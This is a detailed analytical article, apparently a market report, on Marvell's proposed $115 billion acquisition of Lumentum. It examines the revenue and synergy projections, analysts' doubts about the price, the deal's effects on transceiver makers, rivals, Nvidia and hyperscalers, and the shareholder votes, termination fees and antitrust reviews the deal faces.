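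About $60 billion of the $550 billion total addressable market (TAM) comes from combining the companies, mostly in near-packaged and co-packaged optics. The other $490 billion is the sum of the markets they already expected to serve separately. On the call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said that the $115 billion price was about equal to Lumentum's 2030 TAM, which leaves about $375 billion for Marvell's. By the companies' own numbers, the combined market is about 12% larger than the sum of the parts, though Murphy told investors that it was much larger.

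The $60 billion also may not be new spending. Hyperscalers will buy optical engines for their processors whether or not Marvell owns Lumentum, and both companies already planned to sell parts for those engines. The merger would expand Marvell's market by letting it sell the complete engine, including parts that other suppliers would have provided, but customers would not spend more.

### The projections for fiscal 2031

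Marvell filed its Form S-4, the document that asks shareholders to approve the new shares, at the start of December. According to EconoTimes' *Marvell Projects $115 Billion Combined Revenue by Fiscal 2031 With Lumentum Deal* (2026), the updated merger presentation projects combined revenue of $115 billion in fiscal 2031, which is roughly calendar 2030. The figure matches the price of Lumentum only by coincidence. The projected revenue consists of $79 billion from Marvell, $25 billion from Lumentum and $11 billion of revenue synergies, sales that neither company would make alone.

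All three numbers are ambitious. Marvell's revenue should reach about $12.2 billion in fiscal 2027, 50% more than the year before. To get from there to $79 billion, it would have to grow by about 60% a year for four years. Lumentum, which should have sales of about $4.7 billion in calendar 2026, would have to grow by about 52% a year.

Lumentum would therefore be priced higher than Marvell relative to projected revenue, even though it is expected to grow more slowly. At the announced price, Marvell would pay 4.6 times Lumentum's projected 2030 revenue, using shares that valued Marvell at 3 times its own projected revenue for that year. Lumentum would contribute 24% of the two companies' total standalone revenue in 2030, but its shareholders would own 33% of the combined company. Lumentum's higher operating margin justifies part of that difference, though probably not all of it.

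Marvell's earnings targets for fiscal 2031 are more than $35 a share with Lumentum and more than $30 without it, 金融界 reports. At $30 a share, the deal would need to add $13.6 billion of profit to cover the 454 million new shares without lowering earnings per share. That is 54% of Lumentum's projected revenue, compared with the 37% of revenue that Lumentum earned as adjusted profit in the latest quarter.

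The table shows how the pieces add up if Lumentum keeps 40% of its revenue as profit, the extra sales earn the same margin and the number of shares stays the same.

| Included in fiscal 2031 profit | Profit | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell alone | $27.7 billion | $30 |
| Marvell and Lumentum, no synergies | $37.7 billion | $27.40 |
| With $1 billion of cost savings, less tax | $38.6 billion | $28.00 |
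| With $11 billion of extra sales as well | $43.0 billion | $31.20 |
| Marvell's target for the combined company | $48.2 billion | $35 |

On these assumptions, the merger would lower Marvell's earnings per share in 2031 unless the extra sales appear. Even with those sales, earnings would fall well short of $35 a share. To reach $35, Lumentum and the synergies together would have to supply $20.5 billion of profit on $36 billion of revenue, a margin of 57%. Marvell may expect Lumentum's margins to rise sharply, or plan to buy back shares with the combined cash flow. Both targets are also minimums, so the real difference between them may be smaller than $5. The conclusion that the merger needs the extra sales is firmer, because without them Lumentum would need a margin of about 51% to avoid lowering Marvell's earnings per share.

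Those sales are the least certain part of the forecast. EconoTimes reports that in the S-4, Marvell declines to present the synergy figures as guidance or goals, a caution it doesn't extend to the other projections. Marvell said the $11 billion assumes that the combined company captures more of its market. But the companies' separate revenues total $104 billion, or 21% of a $490 billion market, and the combined company's $115 billion is also 21% of a $550 billion market. The $11 billion could come from applying the same market share to the $60 billion that the merger adds to the addressable market. If so, overestimating that $60 billion would also inflate the synergy figures.

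### The objections on the investor call

Murphy spent much of the question period on 2 November defending the price. 金融界 names three analysts who pressed him on it: Timothy Arcuri of UBS, Arya, and Tom O'Malley of Barclays.

Arya said Marvell was paying about one times Lumentum's 2030 total addressable market (TAM), while Marvell's own market value was less than half of its TAM. These figures use Marvell share prices from different dates. The $115 billion is based on the price before the talks became public, when Marvell was worth about 60% of its TAM. Using that price for both, Lumentum is still about 1.6 times as expensive as Marvell relative to TAM, close to the result from projected 2030 revenue. Murphy responded by comparing the deal with Marvell's purchase of Inphi, which had also looked expensive at the time.

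The analysts also worried that Marvell was buying at the peak of a shortage. Murphy replied that tight supply was not his reason for acting now, but that doesn't settle whether the price is too high, because scarcity affects Lumentum's earnings whatever Marvell's motive. There are signs that it has raised them a lot. 鲍 reports that Lumentum had expected to need quarterly revenue of $2 billion before its gross margin passed 50%, but the margin passed that level in the June quarter on half that revenue. Better products and fuller factories explain some of this, and Hurlston credits the premium prices Lumentum can charge for its technology. Competitors' new laser capacity will put pressure on those prices at about the time Marvell takes over.

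Murphy said that scale-up links would start to ship in volume in 2027 and that Marvell wanted to help define the market while it was young. Hurlston called the merger one strong business multiplied by another, and said Lumentum had also considered staying independent and buying other companies itself. Marvell's own outlook supports Murphy's claim about timing. In December, he told investors that Marvell's scale-up optics could reach a yearly rate of more than $1 billion by the end of fiscal 2028 and several billion in fiscal 2029, according to EconoTimes. Fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, at most a few weeks after the planned closing, so the merger would not contribute to the first $1 billion.

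Simon Leopold of Raymond James asked how the deal fitted with what Marvell had told investors on 6 October, less than four weeks earlier. The October plan, which did not include Lumentum, set a revenue goal of $20 billion for fiscal 2028 and a path toward $80 billion. Interconnect products, Marvell's chips and optics for links, would grow by 60% to 70% a year from fiscal 2026 and reach $37.5 billion in fiscal 2031. Murphy said the merger followed the same logic and would speed up the plan. Durn added that the goals for Marvell alone still stood and that everything from the deal would be in addition to them.

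Tore Svanberg of Stifel asked whether the $37.5 billion figure had changed. Murphy said it had not, and described Lumentum's view of the market as third-party validation. Lumentum's view is weak support because the company forecasts demand from many of the same customers as Marvell and had just agreed to be bought for Marvell shares.

Durn's answer reassures shareholders about Marvell but weakens the case for the price. If Marvell can multiply its revenue more than sixfold with other companies' lasers, a laser shortage does not seriously threaten its plan, and Lumentum has to justify $115 billion by what it adds. Marvell has since become more confident about going alone. On 1 December it raised its fiscal 2028 goal, which still excludes Lumentum, to more than $22 billion.

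### How good a precedent is Inphi?

Murphy said on the call that Inphi's business was on track to have grown more than tenfold since Marvell announced the purchase in October 2020. 金融界's summary incorrectly dates the purchase to 2016, the year Murphy became chief executive.

The claim looks plausible as a forecast. Inphi had sales of about $680 million in 2020. The October growth rates imply that Marvell's interconnect products together brought in between $2.6 billion and $3.6 billion in fiscal 2026. That is four to five times Inphi's 2020 sales, though not all of it came from Inphi. At the planned rate, interconnect sales would pass ten times Inphi's 2020 sales during fiscal 2028.

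Lumentum's sales would have to far exceed projections for the deal to pay off as well as Marvell's purchase of Inphi. Marvell paid about $10 billion for Inphi, roughly 15 times Inphi's sales that year. If those sales grow tenfold, the price will have been about 1.5 times Inphi's yearly sales. The announced price for Lumentum is 4.6 times the revenue projected for 2030, or 3.2 times if the deal is credited with all $11 billion of synergies. To match Inphi's ratio, Lumentum would need about $78 billion of yearly sales, three times the projection.

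Marvell bought Inphi before ChatGPT, when few investors expected AI data centers to need so many optical links, and much of the later growth came from a boom that the price didn't reflect. Investors had already seen that boom when Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, whose shares had more than doubled in 2026. Inphi was also a fabless chip designer like Marvell, so that purchase is little guide to how Marvell would run laser factories. It does show that Marvell can keep an acquired optical business growing and retain some of its leaders.

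Marvell bought Celestial AI more recently. That purchase has no results to judge yet, so its terms are more useful for comparison. Futurum Group's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* puts the initial price at about $3.25 billion, with up to $2.25 billion more in shares if Celestial meets its targets. Around 40% of the maximum price depended on performance. Lumentum's owners would receive all of their shares at closing, regardless of how the business performed afterward.

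The Celestial deal also shows how expensive paying in shares can become. Marvell valued the stock portion at $2.25 billion when it announced the deal, and the roughly 24.5 million shares it issued were worth $6.2 billion by 28 October. If Murphy is right about Marvell's prospects, the 454 million shares for Lumentum will cost Marvell much more than their price today suggests.

### Analysts' views of the price

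Arya remained unconvinced in December. Moadel quotes him calling the long-range targets tied to Lumentum "too aggressive." In November, Axel Rudolph, chief technical analyst at the trading firm IG, called the deal a huge gamble and said investors were entitled to ask whether Marvell was overpaying. BlockBeats, a Chinese news service that 金融界 also quotes, thought investors accepted the move into optics but objected to the price, the payment in shares and the long wait.

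Jefferies is more favorable. It kept its Buy rating on Marvell after the December results, with a target of $250, which it had just cut from $450. The new target was about 74% above the share price the morning after the results, and almost exactly the price at which Marvell traded before the talks became public. The rating and target reflect Jefferies' view of Marvell as a whole, not just the deal.

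Dolphin's estimate gives some support to the current terms. It values Lumentum alone at 20 to 25 times its $40 earnings target, or $800 to $1,000 a share. The headline offer of $1,132 was 13% above the top of that range, while the roughly $657 on offer in early December was 18% below the bottom. At that lower price, Lumentum looks like a bargain if Marvell's shares are fairly priced at $146. But Marvell's managers presumably think those shares are worth much more, and Marvell would give 4.5 of them for every Lumentum share. Dolphin notes that Lumentum's shareholders think they are selling too cheaply, while Marvell's think they are paying too much.

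## What the deal means for customers and rivals

The merged company would be the leading supplier of transceiver DSPs and a leading supplier of transceiver lasers, and it would also sell finished transceivers. Many transceiver makers would depend on a competitor for both parts.

### Who buys from whom

A transceiver maker buys the DSP, the laser driver and the amplifier from a chip designer such as Marvell, and the lasers from a company such as Lumentum. The transceiver maker assembles and tests the module, then sells it to a hyperscaler or to a company that builds servers and switches. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest transceiver makers. According to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell’s acquisition of Lumentum could challenge Broadcom’s market leadership, says TrendForce*, Chinese companies are among the leading suppliers of 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s modules.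 They rely heavily on Marvell's DSPs and on lasers from companies such as Lumentum.

Lumentum has competed with these customers since it bought Cloud Light in 2023. According to 虎嗅网, Lumentum's systems business, which includes transceivers, optical circuit switches and industrial lasers, had revenue of $510 million in the quarter to 26 September 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier. 鲍 reports that Hurlston said in August that Lumentum had often reached the market before larger transceiver makers and expected to keep the market share it gained that way. These larger makers probably include buyers of Lumentum's lasers.

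Marvell sells modules too, but mainly for links between data centers. Transceiver makers buy mainly chips from Marvell. On the 2 November investor call, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur estimated that the company has more than 70% of the DSP market, according to 金融界.

| Product | Position of Marvell or Lumentum | Other important suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| DSPs | Marvell has over 70%, by Sur's estimate | Broadcom, Credo, MaxLinear |
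| Drivers and amplifiers | Marvell is a large supplier | MACOM, Semtech |
| InP lasers | Lumentum is first, by TechInsights' ranking | Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo Electric |
| Transceivers | Lumentum is smaller than the leaders | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent |

Recent market shares for lasers and transceivers are hard to find, but TrendForce gives a forecast for the much broader market for wired communications chips. It expects Marvell to rank fourth in 2026 and Lumentum eighth. Together they would have nearly 7% of that market and rank third, behind Nvidia and Broadcom. That figure covers many kinds of chip, so it is a poor measure of how much a transceiver maker depends on the two companies.

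Telecom customers have a similar problem. Dolphin Research estimates that parts for telecom networks and links between data centers bring in about 40% of Lumentum's revenue, compared with 23% for data center laser chips. Some telecom equipment makers, including Ciena and Nokia, compete with Marvell by designing their own coherent DSPs. Any that buy lasers from Lumentum would be buying from a rival after the merger.

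Lumentum's other customers matter less to the deal. Angel Liu (2026), in *Marvell-Lumentum talks put optical supply chain in focus*, thought Lumentum's contracts with major customers, including Apple, could make an acquisition difficult. But Dolphin puts consumer and industrial components, mostly 3D sensing, at only about 3% of revenue. Lumentum also makes lasers for cutting and welding. Deutscher (2026), in *Marvell to acquire optical component maker Lumentum in massive $115B deal*, says that business's future is unclear and notes that buyers sometimes spin off units that don't fit.

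### When it would pay to squeeze a customer

The combined company could charge other transceiver makers more for lasers or DSPs, deliver them late, or supply its own module factories first. The other makers' modules would then cost more or arrive later, and hyperscalers might buy some from Lumentum instead.

Whether this pays depends on how many of those sales the combined company would win. Suppose a transceiver maker pays the combined company a hypothetical $150 for the DSP, driver and amplifier in one module, and $100 for the lasers. The company would earn about $153 in gross profit on these parts, at Marvell's latest gross margin of 58% and the 65% that Dolphin estimates for data center laser chips.

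Let *P* be that profit, *A* the extra profit from making and selling the whole module, and *d* the share of the rival's lost sales that the combined company wins. Cutting off the rival pays only if

$$d\,(P + A) > P \quad\text{or}\quad d > \frac{P}{P + A}$$

If *A* is $50, the combined company has to win three quarters of the sales its rival loses. If *A* is $150, it has to win about half, and if *A* is $300, a third. The tactic is therefore more tempting when module margins are high.

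Lumentum would find it hard to win half. Its module business is smaller than those of the market leaders, and a hyperscaler that loses one supplier can turn to others it has already approved. According to Dolphin, data center laser chips are also the core of Lumentum's profit. They brought in about $690 million in fiscal 2026, or 23% of revenue, and roughly $450 million remained after production costs. Much of that presumably came from other transceiver makers.

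During a laser shortage, the combined company could profit from refusing to sell lasers to rivals, as long as it had the capacity to build more modules and customers willing to buy them. It would lose no laser sales, because it could put the same lasers in its own modules. It would earn at least as much on the parts as before, plus $150 on each module.

It could also charge more for scarce lasers, which would increase profit without requiring it to make more modules. Contracts that set prices in advance, such as Lumentum's recent ones for pump lasers, prevent this until they expire. Long-term contracts also limit how many lasers Lumentum can keep for itself. Hurlston says customers have already claimed nearly all of its output until early 2029. The combined company would have more freedom after that, though new factories may have eased the shortage by then.

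Overcharging transceiver makers for DSPs is more likely to backfire. A maker that gets a bad price from Marvell can design its next module around a DSP from Broadcom, Credo or MaxLinear. The maker's customers then have to test the new module, which takes time, but the maker keeps most of its sales. In the example, Marvell would lose about $88 of profit on each module and gain almost nothing.

Marvell also has more to lose than Lumentum's module business could gain, even though not all of Marvell's interconnect sales go to transceiver makers. At the growth rates Marvell gave in October 2026, its interconnect products should bring in $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion in fiscal 2027. Lumentum's whole systems business brings in about $2 billion a year at its latest rate.

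Customers couldn't all leave quickly, though. If Marvell has 70% of the DSP market, the other suppliers share 30%, so they would have to increase their sales by 23% to take over even a tenth of Marvell's. They would need more foundry capacity to do that. Marvell could probably raise prices a little or provide slightly worse service for a while without losing many customers.

Lumentum can already favor its own modules when lasers are in short supply. The merger might weaken that incentive, because rivals that can't get lasers also buy fewer DSPs. But Marvell doesn't currently have a business selling transceivers for use inside data centers, so the merger would give it a new reason to use its DSPs to help one. It could also sell DSPs and lasers as a package.

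Such a package is probably the most realistic danger, because the combined company wouldn't have to refuse to sell to anyone. It could offer scarce lasers first to customers that also choose Marvell's DSPs. Most transceiver makers would accept rather than leave their factories idle. The losses would fall mainly on Credo and MaxLinear, which have no lasers to offer. Over time transceiver makers would lose too, because fewer DSP suppliers would be competing for their business.

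Transceiver makers tell their suppliers how many parts they expect to need and when their next designs will be ready. A supplier that also competes with them could use that information to set its prices or time its own products. The combined company could promise to keep its sales teams apart, but customers would find it hard to check whether it did.

### What Murphy and Hurlston promised

On the call, Sur asked whether a move into pluggable modules would put Marvell in competition with the companies that buy its DSPs, amplifiers and drivers, and so give other DSP suppliers an opening. Murphy replied that Marvell has long been flexible. It sells its own modules for links between data centers and also sells coherent DSPs to other companies, and he said the balance between the two would not change. Hurlston added that Lumentum supplies lasers to nearly all of its competitors and that the industry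 depends on companies that both compete and cooperate.

These are good precedents, especially Lumentum's, because the company has kept selling lasers to rivals through a severe shortage. Murphy's example is less relevant because Marvell earns most of its DSP revenue from companies that make transceivers for use inside data centers, while its own modules link separate data centers and compete with a different, smaller group of products. Neither man made a binding commitment, such as guaranteed supply or equal prices for all customers.

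Hurlston also said several module makers had expressed support on the day of the announcement, but none appears to have done so publicly. A company that needs lasers from Lumentum and DSPs from Marvell has little to gain by criticizing them, so its private support is weak evidence of where it will place its next order.

Transceiver makers could start moving those orders to rival DSP makers before the merger closes and Marvell gains any lasers. In *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028*, Jay Liu (2026) sees this possible shift as another challenge for the deal, along with the shrinking takeover premium. In November, the companies expected to close in the first half of 2028. That would give rivals more than a year to win over customers, long enough for a transceiver maker to choose a different DSP for its next module.

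The promise that nothing will change is also hard to reconcile with the $11 billion of revenue synergies that Marvell projects for fiscal 2031. Marvell attributes them to a larger share of its market, so at least some of those sales would come at other suppliers' expense.

Much of that competition would probably be in near-packaged and co-packaged optics. The combined company could hurt transceiver makers there without withholding anything from them, by selling complete optical engines directly to hyperscalers, which would then need fewer pluggable modules. Transceiver makers can build optical engines too, but they would need the high-power lasers that Lumentum is furthest behind in supplying. How the combined company treats rivals in that market is likely to matter more in 2030 than how it treats them in the market for today's modules.

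### Broadcom and Coherent

The combined company would resemble Broadcom, which already designs switch chips, custom AI chips and DSPs and makes its own EML and CW lasers. Marvell has a similar range of chips, and Lumentum would add the lasers it lacks.

| | Marvell with Lumentum | Broadcom | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network switch chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Custom AI chips | Yes | Yes | No |
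| DSPs for data center modules | Yes | Yes | Mostly buys them |
| InP lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transceivers | Yes | Mostly sells parts for them | Yes |
| Optical circuit switches | Yes | No | Yes |

The combined company would have a wider range of optical products than Broadcom, but Broadcom has been developing switches and lasers under one owner for years, while Marvell would start that work after closing. On the investor call, Durn put the companies' combined annual revenue at $17.7 billion, based on their latest quarters, and their non-GAAP operating margin at 39%. Murphy expects the combined company to be among the five largest suppliers of chips for AI infrastructure. He also described it as the clear leader in optical connectivity, much larger than the next competitor, though TrendForce ranks Broadcom ahead of it in the broader market for wired communications chips.

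Broadcom could gain customers from the merger in the short run. A transceiver maker that worries about Marvell can buy both DSPs and lasers from Broadcom, which sells fewer finished modules and so competes with it less directly. Broadcom could also copy the package of lasers and DSPs, depending on how many lasers it can spare from its own co-packaged optics.

Coherent's position is more mixed. Like Lumentum, it makes lasers and transceivers, but it has to buy most of its DSPs. After the merger, the largest DSP supplier would own Coherent's closest rival, so Coherent would have good reason to move its DSP orders to Broadcom or a smaller company. Coherent could also gain laser customers who no longer trust Lumentum, though it too competes with them in transceivers. Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric would be safer suppliers for those customers in that respect, if they have lasers to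 sell.

The merger is both an opportunity and a threat for small DSP designers such as Credo and MaxLinear. Transceiver makers will want a second DSP supplier, and these companies can offer to develop chips with them. But if lasers stay scarce and the combined company bundles them with DSPs, a better or cheaper DSP may not be enough to win the order.

### Nvidia as customer, competitor and investor

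Nvidia invested $2 billion in each company in 2026, before the merger agreement. It announced its partnership with Lumentum in March, before the merger talks began in the summer. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, describes the terms of both partnerships in *輝達兩家公司都有投資 邁威爾千億美元併Lumentum 黃仁勳事前表態了* (2026). The Lumentum partnership runs for several years and covers joint research, access to production capacity, and Nvidia's promised multibillion-dollar purchases of advanced lasers. The Marvell partnership covers silicon photonics and custom chips that work with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's program for connecting other companies' processors to its scale-up networks.

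Nvidia would own a small stake in the combined company and have far more influence as a buyer of lasers than as a shareholder. If its preferred shares in Lumentum convert one for one, they would become about 12.9 million Marvell shares, worth about $1.9 billion at early December prices. Its other $2 billion, invested in Marvell, would have bought 23.5 million shares at about $85, Marvell's price at the start of 2026. Nvidia would then own about 2.6% of the combined company, or less if it paid a higher price.

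Nvidia also competes with Marvell. Both companies sell network switches, and a hyperscaler that orders a custom AI processor from Marvell may buy fewer GPUs from Nvidia. After the merger, Nvidia would be buying lasers for its co-packaged switches from a company that helps Nvidia's customers replace its GPUs. If lasers ran short, the combined company might want to supply its own custom-chip customers first. Nvidia's capacity rights should protect it while its agreement with Lumentum lasts, but the risk would grow when the agreement came up for renewal.

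Even so, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to favor the deal. Murphy and Hurlston phoned him before the announcement, and he responded positively, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Hurlston told Fox Business on 2 November that Nvidia had reacted very positively and believed the combined company could supply it with more products sooner. Both accounts are weaker evidence than a public statement from Nvidia would be, because Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and Hurlston had a deal to promote.

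金融界's *AI光互连赛道迎来史诗级整合！1150亿美元超级并购获英伟达(NVDA.US)黄仁勋背书* (2026) takes Huang's support as a sign that Nvidia wants its important suppliers to consolidate, because optical links have become a bottleneck for large data centers. Nvidia may also support the deal because of Broadcom, its strongest competitor in switches and a designer of custom AI chips for several hyperscalers. TrendForce thinks the merger could help Nvidia and the cloud companies rely less on Broadcom. A stronger Marvell would take some business from Nvidia, but it might take more from Broadcom. Through NVLink Fusion, Nvidia can still earn money when a customer chooses a custom chip from Marvell.

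### What hyperscalers would gain and risk

Marvell and Lumentum promise hyperscalers pretested optical links that reach the market sooner. A hyperscaler would also have one company to call when a link failed. Hurlston said hyperscalers already prefer Lumentum for InP lasers and optical switches, while Marvell works with the same customers on the design of their systems. The combined company could therefore plan the lasers while the customer was still designing its processor.

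Hyperscalers would also gain a second supplier with nearly the same product range as Broadcom. This matters most to hyperscalers that buy custom chips, because few companies can design them. A hyperscaler could ask both companies to bid for a whole system, including the optics, and use each bid to push down the other's price.

The main risk for a hyperscaler is that it could choose its optical supplier only once per processor generation. Today it can buy pluggable modules from several makers, and those makers can choose among several suppliers of DSPs and lasers. If one module is too expensive, the hyperscaler can order another that fits the same socket. With co-packaged optics, it has to choose the optical engine when it designs the processor, perhaps two or three years before it installs the machines. If the supplier then raised prices or fell behind, the hyperscaler would have to redesign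 the package to switch to another.

Relying on one company for everything also makes its problems more disruptive. A fault at a laser plant already delays transceivers. If the same company supplied the processor, switch and optics as a matched set, a laser shortage could also leave finished processors sitting in a warehouse. A hyperscaler that bought each part separately could at least try to use another company's optics.

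The deal would affect hyperscalers differently. A company that already designs its AI chips with Marvell could benefit from working more closely with it on lasers and might get better access to them. Google designs many of its AI chips with Broadcom, so any lasers it buys from Lumentum would come from Broadcom's main rival. Google would have more reason to insist on guaranteed supply or to develop other laser makers as suppliers.

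Hyperscalers have enough buying power to protect themselves. One direct customer brought Marvell about $1.15 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026, so Marvell has a strong reason not to offend its largest buyers. Hyperscalers can sign long contracts, help pay for factories, and require suppliers to follow published standards so that another company's laser or optical engine will fit. Those that want several sources of modules can also protect transceiver makers by asking Lumentum to keep supplying all of them. Smaller cloud companies have much less leverage, so they would probably be hurt first if the combined company favored some buyers over others.

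## Votes, regulators and termination fees

Marvell can buy Lumentum only if both companies' shareholders vote for the deal and regulators in several countries allow it. By 5 December 2026, both boards had unanimously approved the agreement, and Marvell had filed its Form S-4 to register the new shares. That day, EconoTimes described the shareholder votes and regulatory reviews as the next steps.

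| Condition | Who decides | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the new shares | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Marvell had filed |
| Marvell vote | Majority of votes cast | Still to come |
| Lumentum vote | Majority of all shares | Still to come |
| Antitrust approval | Authorities in the United States, China and elsewhere | Still to come |
| Foreign-investment approval | National governments | Still to come |

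### The two votes

Marvell can't issue the new shares until the SEC declares their registration effective. Marvell (2021) gave the same warning to the owners of Innovium, a switch-chip designer it was buying with shares. SEC staff usually take about a month to send their first comments, and companies often amend the filing before sending it to shareholders. The votes will therefore probably happen in the first half of 2027.

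Lumentum is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires a majority of all its shares to approve a merger, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Lumentum has about 90.6 million shares, so the merger needs about 45.3 million votes in favor. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, more than 62.5% of those votes must be in favor.

Marvell needs a vote because Nasdaq requires a listed company to get shareholder approval before it issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones to buy another company. Marvell would issue about 454 million shares, or 52% of its existing ones. The rule requires only a majority of the votes cast, so at 80% turnout the owners of just over 40% of Marvell's shares could approve the deal.

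Marvell may also have to ask shareholders to raise the number of shares it can issue. Its charter set a limit of 1.25 billion common shares when it moved its legal home to Delaware in 2021. The existing and new shares would total about 1.33 billion, so Marvell needs to raise the limit unless it has already done so since 2021.

Marvell's vote looks harder to win, even though its threshold is lower. 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)1150亿美元“世纪联姻”遇冷！股价已跌超40%，专家预计完成概率仅五成* (2026) describes the two votes as the nearest obstacle and notes that Murphy has to convince investors that Marvell isn't buying at the top of the cycle. Investors who blame the deal for the fall in Marvell's share price, and expect the price to recover without it, have a reason to vote no.

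Funds that own both companies have less reason to object to the price. If a fund owns 1% of each, the premium gains it as much on its Lumentum shares as it loses on its Marvell shares. Large index funds are in roughly this position, so they need only decide whether the two companies are worth more together.

The value of Marvell's offer has fallen below the price of Lumentum's shares before the talks became public. A similar fall helped defeat Zoom's attempt to buy Five9, which makes software for call centers. Zoom offered a fixed number of its own shares in July 2021, and by the vote in September those shares had lost more than a quarter of their value. Five9's shares were then trading above the offer, and its shareholders rejected the deal.

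Lumentum's shares were trading 14% below the offer on 9 November, according to 金融界, so shareholders who voted no would be turning down Marvell shares worth more in the market than their own. Merger arbitrageurs also have a reason to vote for the deal. This could change before the vote if Lumentum's profits keep growing faster than Marvell's and investors come to value one Lumentum share at more than 4.5 Marvell shares.

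After a yes vote, Lumentum's shareholders might wait a year for the deal to close. They normally wouldn't vote again if Marvell's share price fell during that time. Those who opposed the deal could sell their shares, but they couldn't ask a Delaware court to set a fairer price, because that right generally doesn't apply when shareholders of a listed company receive other listed shares.

### What each company would owe

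The agreement sets three termination fees. The table lists the triggers that 金融界 reports from regulatory filings, plus a missed deadline, which Ehsan reports.

| Who pays | Amount | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | $3.2 billion | Regulators block the deal, or it misses its final deadline |
| Marvell | $5.8 billion | Marvell's board withdraws its support or accepts another offer |
| Lumentum | $2.9 billion | Lumentum's board withdraws its support or accepts another offer |

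Marvell would owe at most one of its two termination fees. 东方财富网's *迈威尔与Lumentum约定巨额交易终止费 特定情形下双方最高分别支付58亿美元和29亿美元* (2026) reports that Marvell could pay up to $5.8 billion, or $3.2 billion in some cases. The fee for missing the deadline probably applies only if a regulatory approval is still outstanding, as is usual in such agreements.

Marvell's termination fee is $5.8 billion, or 2.5% of its own fully diluted value at its unaffected price, about $232 billion. Lumentum's is $2.9 billion, or 2.5% of the roughly $114 billion Marvell offered for it. As a share of Lumentum's own unaffected value, its fee is more than 2.5%.

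| Value used | Marvell's $5.8 billion | Lumentum's $2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares, unaffected price | 2.6% of $221 billion | 3.5% of $83 billion |
| Diluted shares, unaffected price | 2.5% of $232 billion | 3.1% of $92 billion |
| Diluted shares, headline offer | Not applicable | 2.5% of $114 billion |
| Diluted shares, early December | 4.3% of $135 billion | 4.4% of $66 billion, the value of the offer |

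The market values in the first row are from 凤凰网's *史诗级并购* (2026). The percentages rose by December because the fees are fixed in dollars and Marvell's share price fell. Changing its mind has therefore become relatively more expensive for either board.

The $3.2 billion fee would be a serious cost for Marvell, equal to about 75% of a year's adjusted profit at the latest rate. Lumentum would receive about $32 per diluted share before tax, which would cover only a small part of a large fall in its share price. At 2.8% of the announced $115 billion, the fee is a smaller share of the price than the fees in two deals that failed to get Chinese approval. Qualcomm paid $2 billion, or 4.5% of the price, when it gave up on buying the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Intel paid $353 million, or 6.5%, when it gave up on buying Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chip foundry.

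A shareholder vote against the deal is not among the reported triggers for a termination fee. If the board kept recommending the deal and shareholders rejected it, their company would probably owe no fee, though some agreements make it repay the other side's expenses. Agreements commonly make an exception if a rival bid becomes public before the vote. The company then owes the full fee if shareholders reject the deal and it agrees to another takeover within about a year. Without this exception, shareholders could avoid the fee by voting no and then accepting the rival bid.

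Merger agreements also usually specify how far the buyer must go to satisfy regulators. Some require it to accept any condition, including the sale of any business, while others let it refuse conditions that would seriously damage the combined company. The accounts by Ehsan and 金融界 do not mention such a limit for Marvell. The $3.2 billion fee gives Marvell a reason to accept conditions that would cost it less, whatever the contract requires.

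### How regulators judge a merger between suppliers

Marvell and Lumentum mostly make different parts of the same optical link, so regulators will examine the deal mainly as a vertical merger, between companies at different stages of a supply chain. They will ask whether the combined company could withhold lasers or DSPs from rival transceiver makers, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether customers would pay more as a result. They will also look at the few products both companies make, such as coherent modules for links between data centers. If regulators object to that overlap, Marvell could sell one of the two module businesses without giving up its main reason for the merger.

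In the United States, the companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. If one of the agencies wants to investigate further, it demands internal documents and data, which usually take months to collect. After both companies comply, the agency has another 30 days to review the deal. It normally has to persuade a federal judge to block the deal.

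Under the two American agencies' 2023 guidelines, a share above 50% of the market for a product that rivals depend on suggests that a company could harm them by withholding it. Harlan Sur estimates that Marvell has over 70% of the DSP market. That doesn't make the merger illegal, but it gives the agency a reason to investigate.

In November 2016, the chip supplier Broadcom agreed to buy one of its customers, Brocade. Broadcom also supplied chips to Cisco, which competed with Brocade in switches for storage networks. The FTC allowed the purchase in 2017 on condition that Broadcom keep Cisco's confidential information away from the staff who worked on Brocade's switches. A similar barrier could protect the product plans that transceiver makers share with Marvell and Lumentum.

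The FTC was stricter with Nvidia's plan to buy Arm, whose processor designs many chip companies license. It sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to hold back competitors, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Arm's designs were much harder to replace than Lumentum's lasers, which several other companies also make. But Lumentum's lasers become harder to replace during a shortage, when those companies have few to spare.

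The European Commission reviews a merger if the companies' worldwide and European sales are large enough. EconoTimes mentions the United States, China and "other jurisdictions", so it is unclear whether the Commission will review this deal. A first review takes 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions, and an in-depth review can add up to 125. The Commission can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. Unlike the American agencies, it can block a merger without going to court, though the companies can challenge its decision there.

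The Commission often accepts promises to keep supplying rivals or to keep products compatible. Marvell benefited from such a promise in 2023, when Broadcom was buying the software company VMware. The Commission feared that Broadcom would make VMware's software work less well with Marvell's storage adapters, which competed with Broadcom's, so it required Broadcom to give Marvell the necessary technical access for ten years. Rival transceiver and DSP makers could ask for similar protection from Marvell.

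In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) can review a merger between foreign companies if both have large enough sales there. Marvell and Lumentum both supply Chinese transceiver makers. The formal review lasts up to 180 days, but SAMR can take weeks or months to accept a filing as complete and can later pause the review. It also consults Chinese ministries, trade associations and customers, so companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink could explain how much they depend on Marvell's DSPs and Lumentum's lasers.

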